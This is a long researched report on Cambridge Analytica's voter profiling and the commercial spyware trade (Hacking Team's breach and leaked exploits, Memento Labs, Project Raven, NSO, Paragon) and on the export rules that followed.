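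Kogan's company, GSR, aimed to recruit about 200,000 people and paid each participant $3 or $4 to install the app and fill in a survey. SCL covered this cost, $600,000 to $800,000, and paid GSR another £230,000 for predictions of people's personalities. The total is about twice the £305,000 that the Ministry of Defence is known to have paid SCL since 2009. Kogan told the MPs that he turned the app into a "quiz" called thisisyourdigitallife only after this collection was complete.

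About 300,000 people eventually used the app, and Facebook estimated that it had gathered data on up to 87 million people, or nearly 290 for every user. The clearest account of what followed comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which reconstructed it from seized computers, documents and interviews. According to its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020), Kogan compared participants' survey answers with the pages they had "liked" on Facebook and built a model that could estimate a person's personality from likes alone. He could then apply the model to participants' friends, who had not taken the survey.

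GSR and SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to the voter records and consumer data that SCL already held. This linked predicted personalities to the names and addresses of about 30 million American voters. SCL's analysts then used machine learning to score voters on other traits, such as party preference. Some of these scores were based partly on likes for "the Bible" or "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". SCL used the scores to group similar voters, so that a campaign could send each group different advertisements.

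Cambridge Analytica classified people by five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nix liked to illustrate the method with gun rights. A voter who was easily frightened might see an advertisement about intruders breaking into the house.

In the 2014 midterm elections, SCL used the method for a political committee led by John Bolton, later Donald Trump's national security adviser, and divided voters into five personality groups. It claimed a 39% increase in awareness of the campaign's issues among people who received the messages. For another conservative group, it claimed that turnout was 30% higher than predicted. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee mentions no comparison with similar voters who saw no advertisements. The later case of Russia's Social Design Agency shows that a contractor's own figures can be poor evidence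 of its effect.

### What the regulator found

The ICO's investigators examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. They saw no proprietary technology in SCL's methods, which relied mainly on free, widely used software libraries. The company's analysts followed common practice in data science, trying various standard models on each dataset and keeping whichever predicted best.

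SCL also advertised more data than the ICO could find, claiming over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO's partial list for September 2015 includes 3,000 consumer data points on 100 million people, about 500 more on 160 million, and 570 Facebook likes on 30 million. A voter who appeared in every dataset for which the ICO gives a count per person or area would have had about 4,150 data points, only ten of them psychological.

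The predictions were probably also less accurate than advertised. GSR promised in its contract that computer-generated scores could be more accurate than the judgment of close friends, and that it tested its models on people outside the original sample. The ICO thought that accuracy on new people was "likely much lower" than on those whose data had trained the model. This is a common problem because a model can learn the quirks of its examples instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. In internal messages, some SCL staff doubted the reliability of the work and worried about their bosses' public claims. Kogan told the MPs that likes were not a particularly accurate guide to personality, although he had signed a contract that assumed they were.

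The ICO never measured whether the advertisements changed votes. It could not establish which campaigns had used GSR's data, although it suspected the data had been used in the 2016 US presidential election. The US Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 2020 that it could not get SCL's internal communications, which the British authorities had seized. The information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2021 that the senators had not asked her office for them.

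The ICO found no SCL involvement in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early work on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party. The data that Kogan gave SCL covered American voters, so SCL could not have used it in the referendum.

Some news coverage presented these findings as clearing Cambridge Analytica. The International Institute of Communications' summary, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), went well beyond Denham's letter. She wrote that the firm's poor data practices would probably have led to further action had it stayed in business. Byline Times (2020) objected that her letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never claimed that Facebook data linked the firm to the Leave campaigns.

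Former employees disagree about what the findings mean. Alexander Tayler, once chief data officer, said they showed that staff had been "unfairly tarnished". Wylie had described Kogan's data as the foundation of the company, and said that its campaign software, Ripon, ran on algorithms derived from that data. The Canadian firm that built Ripon said it had made a tool for managing door-to-door visits and phone calls, and the ICO described it similarly. Wylie's account of where the data came from has held up well, but there is much less evidence that the data gave the firm unusual power over voters.

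### Was it a weapon?

Brittany Kaiser, another former employee, went further than Wylie, telling the MPs that until 2015 target audience analysis had counted as "weapons grade communications tactics" and that SCL had to tell the British government before using it in another country. In February 2019 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, repeated this claim, citing only her testimony. If such a rule existed, it did not keep the method very secret, because in 2014 NATO's center publicly announced plans to teach it to its staff and then use it to help three countries outside the alliance.

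Cambridge Analytica's voter scores were a different product from the target audience analysis that the State Department bought. That analysis used a few dozen interviews to find out what motivated a small group and whom its members would listen to, while the voter scores relied on millions of Facebook likes and off-the-shelf software. Both involve tailoring a message to its audience, as most advertising does. Wylie said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had partly funded some of the Cambridge research behind Ripon. However, Cambridge researchers published work of this kind openly, and any campaign with enough data could have tried it.

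The SCL election work that most resembled an intelligence operation did not need Facebook data. In St Kitts and Nevis in 2010, an SCL operative posing as a property investor offered the opposition leader a bribe while colleagues filmed him accepting it. The MPs also saw a summary of an SCL management meeting about Argentina, which mentioned false Facebook and Twitter accounts and the use of retired intelligence officers from five countries. In March 2018 Channel 4 broadcast secretly filmed footage of Nix describing bribes and honey traps. He later said he had exaggerated to win a client. The MPs found this hard to believe, and their evidence from the Caribbean supports their doubts.

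### A second market, and the law

SCL owned its methods and resold them to political customers. It stole nothing from its government customers. Nix told the MPs that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had different employees, offices and data. But Wylie called Cambridge Analytica "more of a concept or a brand", and the ICO treated it as a brand of the SCL group. By 2018 one American company in the group supplied staff to both Cambridge Analytica and the defense business.

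British law did little to control this. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee described the industry as largely self-regulated and asked the government to stop firms with sensitive state projects from also taking clients who might undermine those projects. In an example Briant had given the committee, Cambridge Analytica pitched for work with Lukoil, a Russian oil company, while SCL was training NATO staff to counter Russian propaganda. American law requires firms to disclose political work for foreign clients, which is why the Emirati campaign against Qatar is on record. The law does not forbid such work, and Britain had no equivalent in 2019.

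The penalties were for mishandling personal data. In 2017 David Carroll, an American professor, asked Cambridge Analytica what data it held about him. SCL Elections ignored the ICO's order to answer him in full. It pleaded guilty and was fined £15,000 according to the MPs, or £18,000 according to the ICO. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed and about five minutes of the company's revenue at the time. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier order on privacy. Nix had told the MPs in February 2018 that his firm had no Facebook data. He accepted no blame for misleading them, but he is now serving a seven-year ban on acting as a company director.

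Nobody can be sure that the data are gone. Nix certified in April 2017 that SCL had destroyed everything it received from Kogan, but the ICO found that staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. Data that appeared to come from GSR and SCL turned up in private Gmail accounts, and Kogan had shared some of his data with two universities and another company. The ICO made those it contacted certify that they had deleted their copies. Thieves also took laptops from the company after the ICO had returned them.

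SCL and Cambridge Analytica began insolvency proceedings in May 2018, but their people and some of the group's companies stayed in business. Emerdata, a holding company that the group's owners had set up in 2017, was still active in February 2019 with several of the same shareholders, including Nix. SCL Insight, which belonged to Oakes, was also still active. Other former employees started Auspex International, which promised "ethically based" consulting in the Middle East and Africa and said it would tackle extremist ideology, much as SCL had done for the State Department.

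## Hacking Team: what happened after a spyware maker was breached

Hacking Team, a Milan company founded in 2003, sold governments finished spyware, which police forces and intelligence agencies ran themselves, whereas SCL sold them research and training that its staff could also offer to other clients. In July 2015 a hacker broke into Hacking Team and published its source code, emails and client list. Researchers have since traced use of the stolen material to ransomware gangs, a Russian intelligence group and a Chinese-speaking group, so the public record of where the tools went is unusually complete.

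### What the firm sold

Hacking Team's main product was Remote Control System (RCS), also called Da Vinci and Galileo. Once RCS was on a device, the customer could copy files, read emails and instant messages, and switch on the webcam and microphone. The firm called it "the hacking suite for governmental interception". *Police Story* (2014), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, analyzed an Android version and noted the political content of the bait that came with it.

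Customers often needed an exploit to install RCS without the target noticing. Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team’s “Untraceable” Spyware* (2014) found evidence that a single vendor may have supplied these customers with exploits for at least two years, and examined that vendor's relationship with VUPEN, a French exploit firm. An agency that bought RCS may therefore have depended on a second company it had never dealt with.

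Hacking Team said it sold only to governments, and it consistently denied supplying authoritarian ones. Citizen Lab's researchers listed governments they suspected of using its RCS spyware, including those of Sudan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The Economist's 2012 Democracy Index put nine of the suspected users in its lowest category, "authoritarian". But the researchers had only inferred who the users were, and the company could keep denying it as long as no outsider saw its files.

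### The breach

On July 5, 2015, a hacker announced the breach on Twitter and began to publish the firm's data. SecurityWeek's *Flash Player Zero-Day Leaked in Hacking Team Breach Exploited in the Wild* put the total at 400 gigabytes, including emails, source code, passwords, contracts and client lists. Someone using the name Phineas Fisher took credit, and SecurityWeek reported that the same person had attacked Gamma International, another surveillance software company, the year before. Hacking Team had to ask its customers to stop using RCS.

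The documents undercut the firm's denials. SecurityWeek wrote that Hacking Team seemed to be well aware that repressive governments were using its products, and named Sudan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The company continued to deny doing anything illegal, and selling spyware to a repressive government is not always a crime. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to find out whether the firm had broken EU sanctions. She also asked the Italian authorities, because member states enforce EU sanctions. In April 2016 Italy revoked the company's license to sell outside Europe, according to The Hacker News' *'Hacking Team' Loses License to Sell Surveillance Malware Outside Europe* (2016).

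The real user was not always on Hacking Team's client list. Intech Solutions appeared to be a German customer but turned out to be a reseller. Security Affairs' *Deep dive into attribution trove of Hacking Team* concluded from several documents that it served Luxembourg's secret service, codenamed Falcon, and the Iraqi government, codenamed Condor. If Hacking Team chose those code names, it knew who the users were.

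The emails also suggest that some customers relied on the firm's staff to keep surveillance operations running long after the sale. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that in 2013 Hacking Team had apparently lost control of a spy network set up for Italy's military police. To regain control, the company seems to have used a spammers' technique, hijacking a block of internet addresses from another provider.

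### Exploits that lasted days

The files included several zero-days, three of them for Adobe's Flash Player, a browser add-on that many websites then used for video and games. Anyone could now download tools that governments had paid for, along with the documentation. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* described a readme file that listed Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Safari as affected by the first exploit.

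Criminals began using that exploit almost at once. They favor exploit kits, which can be planted on a website to infect visitors automatically. A French researcher who uses the name Kafeine found the exploit in six kits: Angler, Magnitude, Nuclear, Neutrino, Rig and HanJuan. Angler was spreading Cryptowall 3.0, a ransomware program that locks victims' files and demands payment. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, called this one of the fastest such cases on record, "possibly thanks to the detailed instructions left by Hacking Team".

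The best dates come from F-Secure, a Finnish security company that could see attacks on its own customers. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), by one of its researchers, reports that attacks using Flash exploits rose from July 6 to July 9. Adobe issued a patch on July 8, and attacks began to decline about two days later, then jumped again when Angler started using the second Flash flaw. The counts show how closely the attacks followed the news of each flaw, but they do not include the number of people infected. They also do not separate Angler from HanJuan, because F-Secure's software detected both kits with the same rule.

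The second exploit had been in the same archive since July 5, but nobody outside the firm seems to have noticed it for several days. By July 13 the security company Zscaler, in *Hacking Team Leak, Flash 0day, Exploit Payloads And More* (2015), was warning of two more unpatched Flash flaws, which Adobe fixed within days. By then the second exploit was also in wide use. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, found it in five kits and told Windows users to install the newest version of Flash.

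Spies also used the exploits leaked from Hacking Team. The security firm Volexity caught a group called Wekby, which it believed to be Chinese, sending emails titled "Important: Flash update" just as Adobe was about to release the first patch, according to SecurityWeek. FireEye, another security firm, saw one of the other flaws used in an attack on organizations in Japan on the day Adobe fixed it.

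In *The Italian Connection*, a study for the Shadowserver Foundation, Moran and Koehl (2015) looked at how several groups had got hold of the exploits so quickly. They concluded that an unknown supplier, which they called a "digital quartermaster", had built at least two tools for producing attack files and shared them among several operators believed to be in China. If this is right, most of these groups did not need to search the 400 gigabytes themselves, because one skilled team had done it for them.

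The first exploit worked against every Flash user for only three days after the leak, and the second for a little over a week. After that, both were n-days, which worked only against people who had not installed Adobe's patches. Many people had not updated in July 2015, but their number shrank steadily, and Adobe retired Flash at the end of 2020. The patches also stopped governments that had paid for the exploits from using them against anyone who had updated.

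### Scout and the Callisto Group

A patch does not stop the spyware itself, which needs no flaw in the target's software once it is installed. The leaked copy of RCS therefore stayed usable, and at least one espionage group used it.

F-Secure described that group in *Callisto Group*, a report it published in April 2017. In October 2015 the group sent a handful of people fake warnings from Google to steal their email passwords. Early in 2016 it sent invitations to a conference on European security from email accounts it had probably stolen this way. The accounts belonged to people helping to organize the conference, so the invitations were very convincing. Each came with a Word document that contained Scout, the lightest part of RCS. Scout collects basic information and screenshots from a computer so the operator can decide whether to install something more powerful.

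The targets were military personnel, government officials, journalists and think tank staff in Europe and the South Caucasus. According to CyberScoop, the BBC reported that Britain's Foreign Office was a target.

F-Secure and ESET, a Slovak security company, disagree about how much skill this took. ESET said the group reused the leaked source code, which would have required programmers who could read and compile it. F-Secure concluded that the group used ready-made installers also in the leak, and noted that public blog posts explained how to set them up. F-Secure's account is more convincing because it investigated the group in detail, while ESET mentioned it only in passing. If F-Secure is right, a group needed very little expertise to run spyware built for governments.

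Still, the group gained little from it. F-Secure knew of no target whose computer the group had infected. The documents exploited no software flaw, so the recipient had to click an icon and, in recent versions of Word, dismiss a warning. Most antivirus programs already recognized RCS. F-Secure last saw the group use malware in February 2016, but the group continued to set up new sites for stealing passwords every week.

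F-Secure did not say who was behind the group. Its targets suggested a state, but some of its servers had links to online shops selling illegal drugs. In December 2023, the UK government's *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes* stated that officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, ran the group. Britain imposed sanctions on two of its members after an investigation by the National Crime Agency. *Russian threat group COLDRIVER expands its targeting of Western officials* (Shields, 2024), a Google analysis that calls the group COLDRIVER, confirmed that it had used Scout in 2015 and 2016. The first malware that Google believes the group developed itself was SPICA, which probably dates from late 2022. The leak therefore gave an FSB group a working spy program about seven years before the group is known to have written one.

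### Firmware code that turned up four years later

The longest-lasting reuse found so far involves the most specialized code in the leak, a Hacking Team tool called VectorEDK that hid code in a computer's firmware and reinstalled the firm's spyware if someone removed it. Firmware is a small program, stored on a chip on the motherboard, that starts the machine and loads the operating system. Because the hidden code is on that chip, reinstalling Windows or replacing the hard drive does not remove it.

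Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, found a descendant of this tool on two computers. Its *MosaicRegressor* (2020) describes four added firmware components based on the leaked code. Three were close copies of Hacking Team's work. The attackers had written most of the fourth, which installed their own spyware instead of Hacking Team's. Kaspersky knew of only one earlier public case of attackers using malicious firmware of this type.

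The infections of the two computers were part of a larger campaign. Between 2017 and 2019, several dozen diplomatic organizations and nonprofits in Africa, Asia and Europe, all with some connection to North Korea, received other parts of the same spyware. Kaspersky attributed the campaign to a Chinese-speaking group, based on traces of Chinese in the code and a document-building tool common among such groups. It also linked the campaign to Winnti, a known family of hackers, but with low confidence because the only evidence was one shared server address.

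How the attackers changed the firmware is unknown. Hacking Team's instructions required access to the machine, and Kaspersky thought the attackers might have had it, but it saw no suspicious activity beforehand and could not rule out a remote method.

Building firmware implants from scratch is slow and risky, because a mistake can stop the computer from starting. The leaked code removed much of that work. Kaspersky also thought using it reduced the risk of exposure, presumably because stolen code tells investigators less about the attacker.

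The attackers probably needed less than the four years between the leak and this discovery. Kaspersky added a scanner for this kind of malware to its products only at the beginning of 2019, and found the two infections that year. Earlier copies could have gone unnoticed, and few other companies were looking for them.

### The firm carries on

After the breach, Hacking Team still had its code and at least some of the people who understood it, and it soon went back to work. ESET (2018) collected samples of its RCS spyware compiled between September 2015 and October 2017, and detected the new versions in fourteen countries.

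Since anyone could now modify the source code, ESET had to show that these samples came from the firm. It pointed to their version numbers, which continued where Hacking Team's had stopped. Scout had reached version 13 before the breach and version 28 by October 2017. The changes followed the firm's coding style and were in places that only someone who knew the program well would choose. Programs also carry digital certificates meant to identify who made them, and one of the new certificates was in the name of Valeriano Bedeschi, a co-founder of Hacking Team. ESET withheld its strongest evidence so that it could keep tracking the firm, but the evidence it published is hard to explain unless the firm made the samples.

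In ESET's list, a January 2016 sample that appears to be the Callisto Group's is numbered 13, the last number from before the breach. Hacking Team had reached 16 by then. Users of the leaked version had an old copy without updates or support, while paying customers received a new release every few months.

According to ESET, Tablem Limited, a Cyprus-registered firm with reported ties to Saudi Arabia, took a 20% stake in Hacking Team about a year after the breach. ESET did not name the fourteen countries where it detected the spyware, because the operators may work elsewhere. Its findings therefore don't show whether Hacking Team limited itself to Europe after losing its wider license.

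### Memento Labs and Dante

In 2019 InTheCyber Group, a security company based in Lugano, Switzerland, bought Hacking Team and renamed it Memento Labs. The new owner told the magazine Motherboard, "We want to change absolutely everything." In a letter that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in August 2021, Memento Labs (2021) said it sold only to governments and law enforcement agencies and applied for an export license for every contract outside the EU. It also said it continuously monitored a list of countries that respect human rights and limited how many copies of its spyware each customer could install.

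The new management kept more of the old product than the owner's remark suggested. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* (2025) found that Memento kept improving RCS until 2022, then replaced it with Dante, a program that had much in common with later versions of RCS. Memento announced Dante at a surveillance trade conference in 2023, but nobody had publicly identified a copy before the paper.

Kaspersky came across Dante while investigating a simpler spyware program, which it named LeetAgent. In March 2025 people at Russian media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks received personal invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum for experts. Opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect a computer with LeetAgent. Google fixed the Chrome flaw after Kaspersky reported it. Kaspersky traced LeetAgent back to 2022 and found older attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus in which LeetAgent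 had launched a much more sophisticated program. When its researchers removed the protection around that second program, they found the word "Dante" in the code and a reference to version 2.0, which matched the title of the conference talk.

Kaspersky did not see Dante in the March 2025 attacks. It concluded that Memento's tools were behind them because Dante's code was similar to that of the Chrome exploit and the program that loaded the spyware. The similar code is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the identification of Dante itself. Kaspersky is also a Russian company describing attacks on Russian targets, which might raise doubts if Memento disputed the main finding. However, Notebookcheck's *Spyware developer Memento Labs confirms "government client" used its tools* reported that Memento's chief executive confirmed that Dante was its product and that a government client he did not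 name had used it.

Some coverage blurred the difference between a supplier and its customer. In *HackingTeam successor linked to recent Chrome zero-days*, Cimpanu (2025) wrote that Memento Labs "has targeted media outlets" and other organizations. Kaspersky's evidence shows that someone used Memento's software, and Memento says the user was a government. The attackers wrote good Russian, but mistakes in some of their other emails suggested that they were not native speakers. Kaspersky did not name a country.

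The chief executive also told TechCrunch that he thought the customer "didn't even use it anymore". *MementoLabs S.r.l*, a profile by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, took this as a hint that the company does no real vetting of how customers use its product. The remark supports a narrower conclusion, that Memento had lost track of at least one customer. The export licenses and lists of acceptable countries that the firm had stressed in 2021 mostly control who may buy, so Memento would not have learned from them that a client was still using an old copy of Dante on people in Russia and Belarus.

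## Spyware for foreign governments: Project Raven, NSO Group and the rules that followed

Export licenses like Memento's control the sale of a product, but a government can also hire the people who know how to make one. The United Arab Emirates, a former Hacking Team customer, did this through Project Raven, a hacking unit that employed Americans trained in the US military and intelligence agencies. Reuters exposed the unit in January 2019. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* gives the fullest account of how it worked. Three of the unit's managers signed the agreement in September 2021 and accepted its statement of facts as true.

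### The same building, a new employer

Reuters had identified the companies, which the statement does not name, as CyberPoint, a contractor based in Baltimore, and DarkMatter, an Emirati security company. CyberPoint had worked for the Emirati government since about 2009, with American approval. US arms export rules treat helping a foreign government to use certain intelligence systems as a "defense service", which requires permission from the State Department. Under CyberPoint's last agreement, from 2014, everyone involved promised not to target Americans and not to pass controlled information to others without the department's consent.

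Around the end of 2015 the Emirati government moved the contract to DarkMatter. DarkMatter didn't have enough hacking expertise for the work, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay, and they recruited some of their colleagues. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, the three men who later signed the agreement, kept working in the same building at the same terminals.

CyberPoint's lawyers had warned that anyone who moved would need a new license, but none of the three applied for one. For about two months staff of both companies worked side by side, and DarkMatter's managers kept using CyberPoint's controlled information despite protests from some CyberPoint employees.

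### What Karma did

In May 2016 DarkMatter paid an American company about $750,000 for an iPhone exploit delivered through Apple's messaging service. It was "zero-click", meaning the target did not have to open or tap anything. The seller had built in limits, so the phone displayed a notification, the exploit collected no data, and the target or Apple might have been able to trace the attack. DarkMatter's team modified the exploit, added spyware and routed everything through servers that hid its origin. They called the system Karma and its control screen "Karmageddon".

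A hacked phone sent back passwords and authentication tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in to an account. The team used these to enter the target's email and cloud storage, where it could collect data that was not on the phone.

An Apple update made Karma less effective in September 2016. The next month DarkMatter paid another American company more than $1.3 million for a package that included a better exploit. Karma 2, which used that exploit, got into phones in 90% to 95% of attempts until another update in August 2017. In total, DarkMatter spent about $2 million on exploits for roughly fourteen months of reliable access. The team ran thousands of operations with the two versions, so the exploits cost at most about $1,000 per operation, not counting salaries and servers.

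The prosecutors wrote that the unit obtained data from thousands of targets around the world but did not name the targets. According to The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE*, Reuters had found that they included opposition leaders, dissidents and journalists. Reuters also named the emir of Qatar and Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni Nobel Peace Prize winner, as targets. Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst, told Reuters that she left after finding Americans among the targets. In December 2021 Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights campaigner, sued DarkMatter and the three men, alleging that they had hacked her iPhone.

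### The price of leaving without a license

Under the agreement, the Justice Department put off prosecuting the men for three years and promised to drop the charges if they complied. They had to cooperate with the FBI and get approval before taking any hacking job. They also agreed never to hold an American security clearance or work for the Emirati security services again. Baier paid $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000.

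These sums match the men's gains from DarkMatter after US income tax, as given in the statement, so they gave back their earnings but paid no additional fine. Lawfare, a site on national security law, called this type of agreement "extraordinarily lenient". It also noted that the department had never before charged hacking as a violation of the arms export rules, which may explain some of the caution. State Department officials did not confirm to the FBI that Karma fell under those rules until August 2019, near the end of the conduct in the case. But CyberPoint had told the men in advance that they needed a license.

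The Record called all three men former NSA employees, but according to the agreement, Gericke had served in the military and never worked in US intelligence. His background makes the case slightly less about spies changing sides, though Baier and Adams had both done intelligence work.

The case had less effect on the American firms that sold the exploits. The owner of the company that sold the $1.3 million package had told Baier that the product was "EAR99", a category of goods that usually need no export license. The agreement contains no charges against either seller. In 2022, however, Congress barred people leaving certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments' intelligence services for 30 months, and permanently barred them from working for those of a few hostile states. The 30-month ban delays the transfer of skills, but former staff may still have useful knowledge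 when it ends.

### How NSO sells Pegasus

The Emirates also bought ready-made spyware. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist whom Reuters later listed among Raven's targets, received text messages with links that would have installed Pegasus. He sent them to Citizen Lab, whose researchers and the security company Lookout found three zero-days, which Apple fixed within about two weeks.

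NSO Group licenses the same product to many governments. At the 2025 trial of WhatsApp's lawsuit, an NSO executive testified that European customers had paid a standard price of $7 million to monitor 15 phones at once, and more to reach phones abroad. NSO supplies the exploits and keeps replacing them as phone makers fix the flaws. Israel's defense ministry must approve each export.

NSO says it sells only to vetted state agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. In its first transparency report, from June 2021, it described reviewing a country's human rights record before a sale, forbidding misuse in the contract and investigating complaints. It said it had turned down more than $300 million in possible sales and disconnected five customers since 2016. These figures suggest the checks sometimes cost NSO money, but outsiders cannot tell how many abusive customers it accepted.

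Investigators have found many cases of misuse that the checks did not prevent. In July 2021 a group of news organizations working with Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list, and found signs of a Pegasus infection or attempted infection on 37. Journalists and activists were among the confirmed victims. NSO denied that the list was a record of its customers' targets. The phones were not a random sample, so the proportion does not measure how common misuse is.

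Schneier's *NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials* discusses a report that someone also used Pegasus against nine State Department employees. NSO said it had no indication that its tools were involved, but it cancelled the relevant customers' access, which shows that it can cut customers off. It did so only after Reuters asked about the hacking.

Poland has gone furthest in investigating its own purchase of Pegasus. Its prosecutor general told parliament in 2024 that the authorities had used the spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. On December 1, 2026, prosecutors said they had charged nine people over its use. The justice minister alleged that a former national prosecutor had received weekly reports on an opposition lawyer's conversations, including privileged ones (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to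 eavesdropping*). Pegasus is still used elsewhere. In September 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year, in Serbia (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*).

### What the sellers can see

Tusk, Poland's prime minister, whose communications the previous government intercepted, went further, writing that NSO's owner "had full access" to the information collected. He gave no evidence in the post, and he is a political opponent of that government. NSO did not respond to Starks, but it has said for years that only customers operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see the data.

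Amnesty made the narrower claim, based on NSO's internal documents, that the company runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and relay the data, and that it monitors customers' systems. If so, NSO has a great deal of control over an operation, but that does not prove its employees read anyone's messages. WhatsApp's lawyers used similar evidence to argue in 2024 that NSO operated the spyware itself.

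Amnesty found stronger evidence against Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware. Its 2025 investigation suggested that Intellexa had kept the ability to connect remotely to its customers' systems.

Paragon, an Israeli-founded rival that presents itself as the ethical choice, has no technical way to know whether customers misuse its Graphite spyware, or to disable those that do, according to a Wired finding quoted in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026). Paragon also said that Graphite stops working within about 12 hours without updates. If so, the company should be able to disable a customer by withholding them. Citizen Lab confirmed that Graphite had targeted two journalists and two activists, and Paragon cancelled its two contracts with Italy's intelligence services instead of investigating. Cancellation stopped those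 customers from using Graphite further but did not establish who had chosen the targets.

Spyware sellers that can see what their customers do may share legal responsibility for it, and their staff can read state secrets. Without that access, sellers have to rely on what customers tell them.

### Russian hackers with matching exploits

Exploits from these vendors have also turned up in attacks by a government that neither vendor is known to have supplied. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes three attacks that Google observed on visitors to Mongolian government websites. The attackers hid code on the sites, a method called a watering hole because it catches people at a place they already visit. According to TechTarget, the attacks took place in November 2023, February 2024 and July 2024. The first two targeted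 iPhones and the last targeted Chrome on Android, in each case to steal data such as login cookies.

Google's researchers already had copies of the vendors' exploits and compared the code. The iPhone exploit triggered the flaw in exactly the same way as one that Intellexa had used in September 2023, before Apple fixed it. The Chrome exploit was similar to one from NSO, but NSO's version worked on Chrome releases 107 to 124 and the attackers' version worked on only three.

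Google linked the attacks with "moderate confidence" to APT29, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A Google spokesperson said the company had not previously seen the group use the same exploits as commercial vendors, according to The Record's *Google says Russian group targeted Mongolian government with exploits*.

The match does not prove that NSO or Intellexa sold anything to Russia, and Google said it did not know how the attackers had obtained the exploits. They may have bought them from a broker or developer who also supplied the vendors, captured a copy from an infected phone, or stolen one, a possibility Lawfare raised. All the flaws already had patches, and skilled hackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch. That could explain why the attackers used the same flaws, but it is a weaker explanation for the nearly identical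 code. The exploits most likely had a common origin, but that does not show whether the vendors were careless or even knew.

Like Hacking Team's Flash exploits after Adobe's patches, these worked only against people who had not updated.

### What the rules forbid

Governments and one technology company have responded with rules that apply to different parts of the trade.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
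|---|---|---|
| US arms export rules | Americans, including those working abroad | Providing defense services to foreigners without State Department approval |
| Wassenaar Arrangement controls on intrusion software, 2013 | Exporters in the 42 member states, through national laws | Exporting systems that create, deliver or control such software without a license |
| US Entity List, NSO added in 2021 | Anyone exporting American goods, software or technology | Supplying a listed company without a license |
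| Executive Order 14093, 2023 | US federal agencies | Operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant risks to US security or of misuse by foreign governments |
| Pall Mall Process code of practice, 2025 | Governments that choose to support it | Nothing legally, because its commitments are voluntary |
| Court order in WhatsApp's lawsuit, 2025 | NSO | Targeting WhatsApp and its users |

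None of these rules bans commercial spyware altogether, and none stops a foreign government from using spyware it already has.

### Export licenses

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among exporting states on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Controls added in 2013 cover the equipment and software used to build and run spyware, but not the spyware or exploits themselves, so that researchers could share samples of malicious code. Security companies feared that the wording would hinder ordinary defensive work, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The United States did not bring its version into force until 2022. Israel is not a member but bases its controls on the same lists.

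A license requirement leaves the decision to the exporting government, which may want the sale. Italy revoked Hacking Team's license to sell outside Europe only after the breach exposed the company's customers. The biggest visible tightening came in November 2021, when Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much spyware the controls stopped. The British estimate of the number of countries with access still rose from 80 to 100, so the controls have at most slowed the spread.

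*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) described a network of 435 entities in 42 countries connected with the spyware market, including firms that may never handle the software. Roberts and colleagues identified the brokers and resellers between maker and customer as a gap in current policy. A license issued for the maker's sale may not identify the product's final user.

### The Entity List and NSO's new owners

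In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explained that applications for licenses to supply them face a "presumption of denial". The listing makes it harder for NSO to get American technology, but it does not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus.

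NSO's finances worsened afterwards, and in August 2022 it announced that its chief executive would step down and it would cut about 100 jobs. The Pegasus scandal and Israel's shorter list of permitted countries came at about the same time as the listing, so its separate effect is impossible to measure. NSO clearly wants the listing removed. It has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying the US government since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

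In the fall of 2025 NSO said American investors had acquired it, and David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, became its chairman. The film producer Robert Simonds reportedly led the investors. By May 2026 the status of the purchase was unclear, and NSO was still on the list. American ownership would not by itself take NSO off the list, but it could make it easier to persuade officials in Washington to do so.

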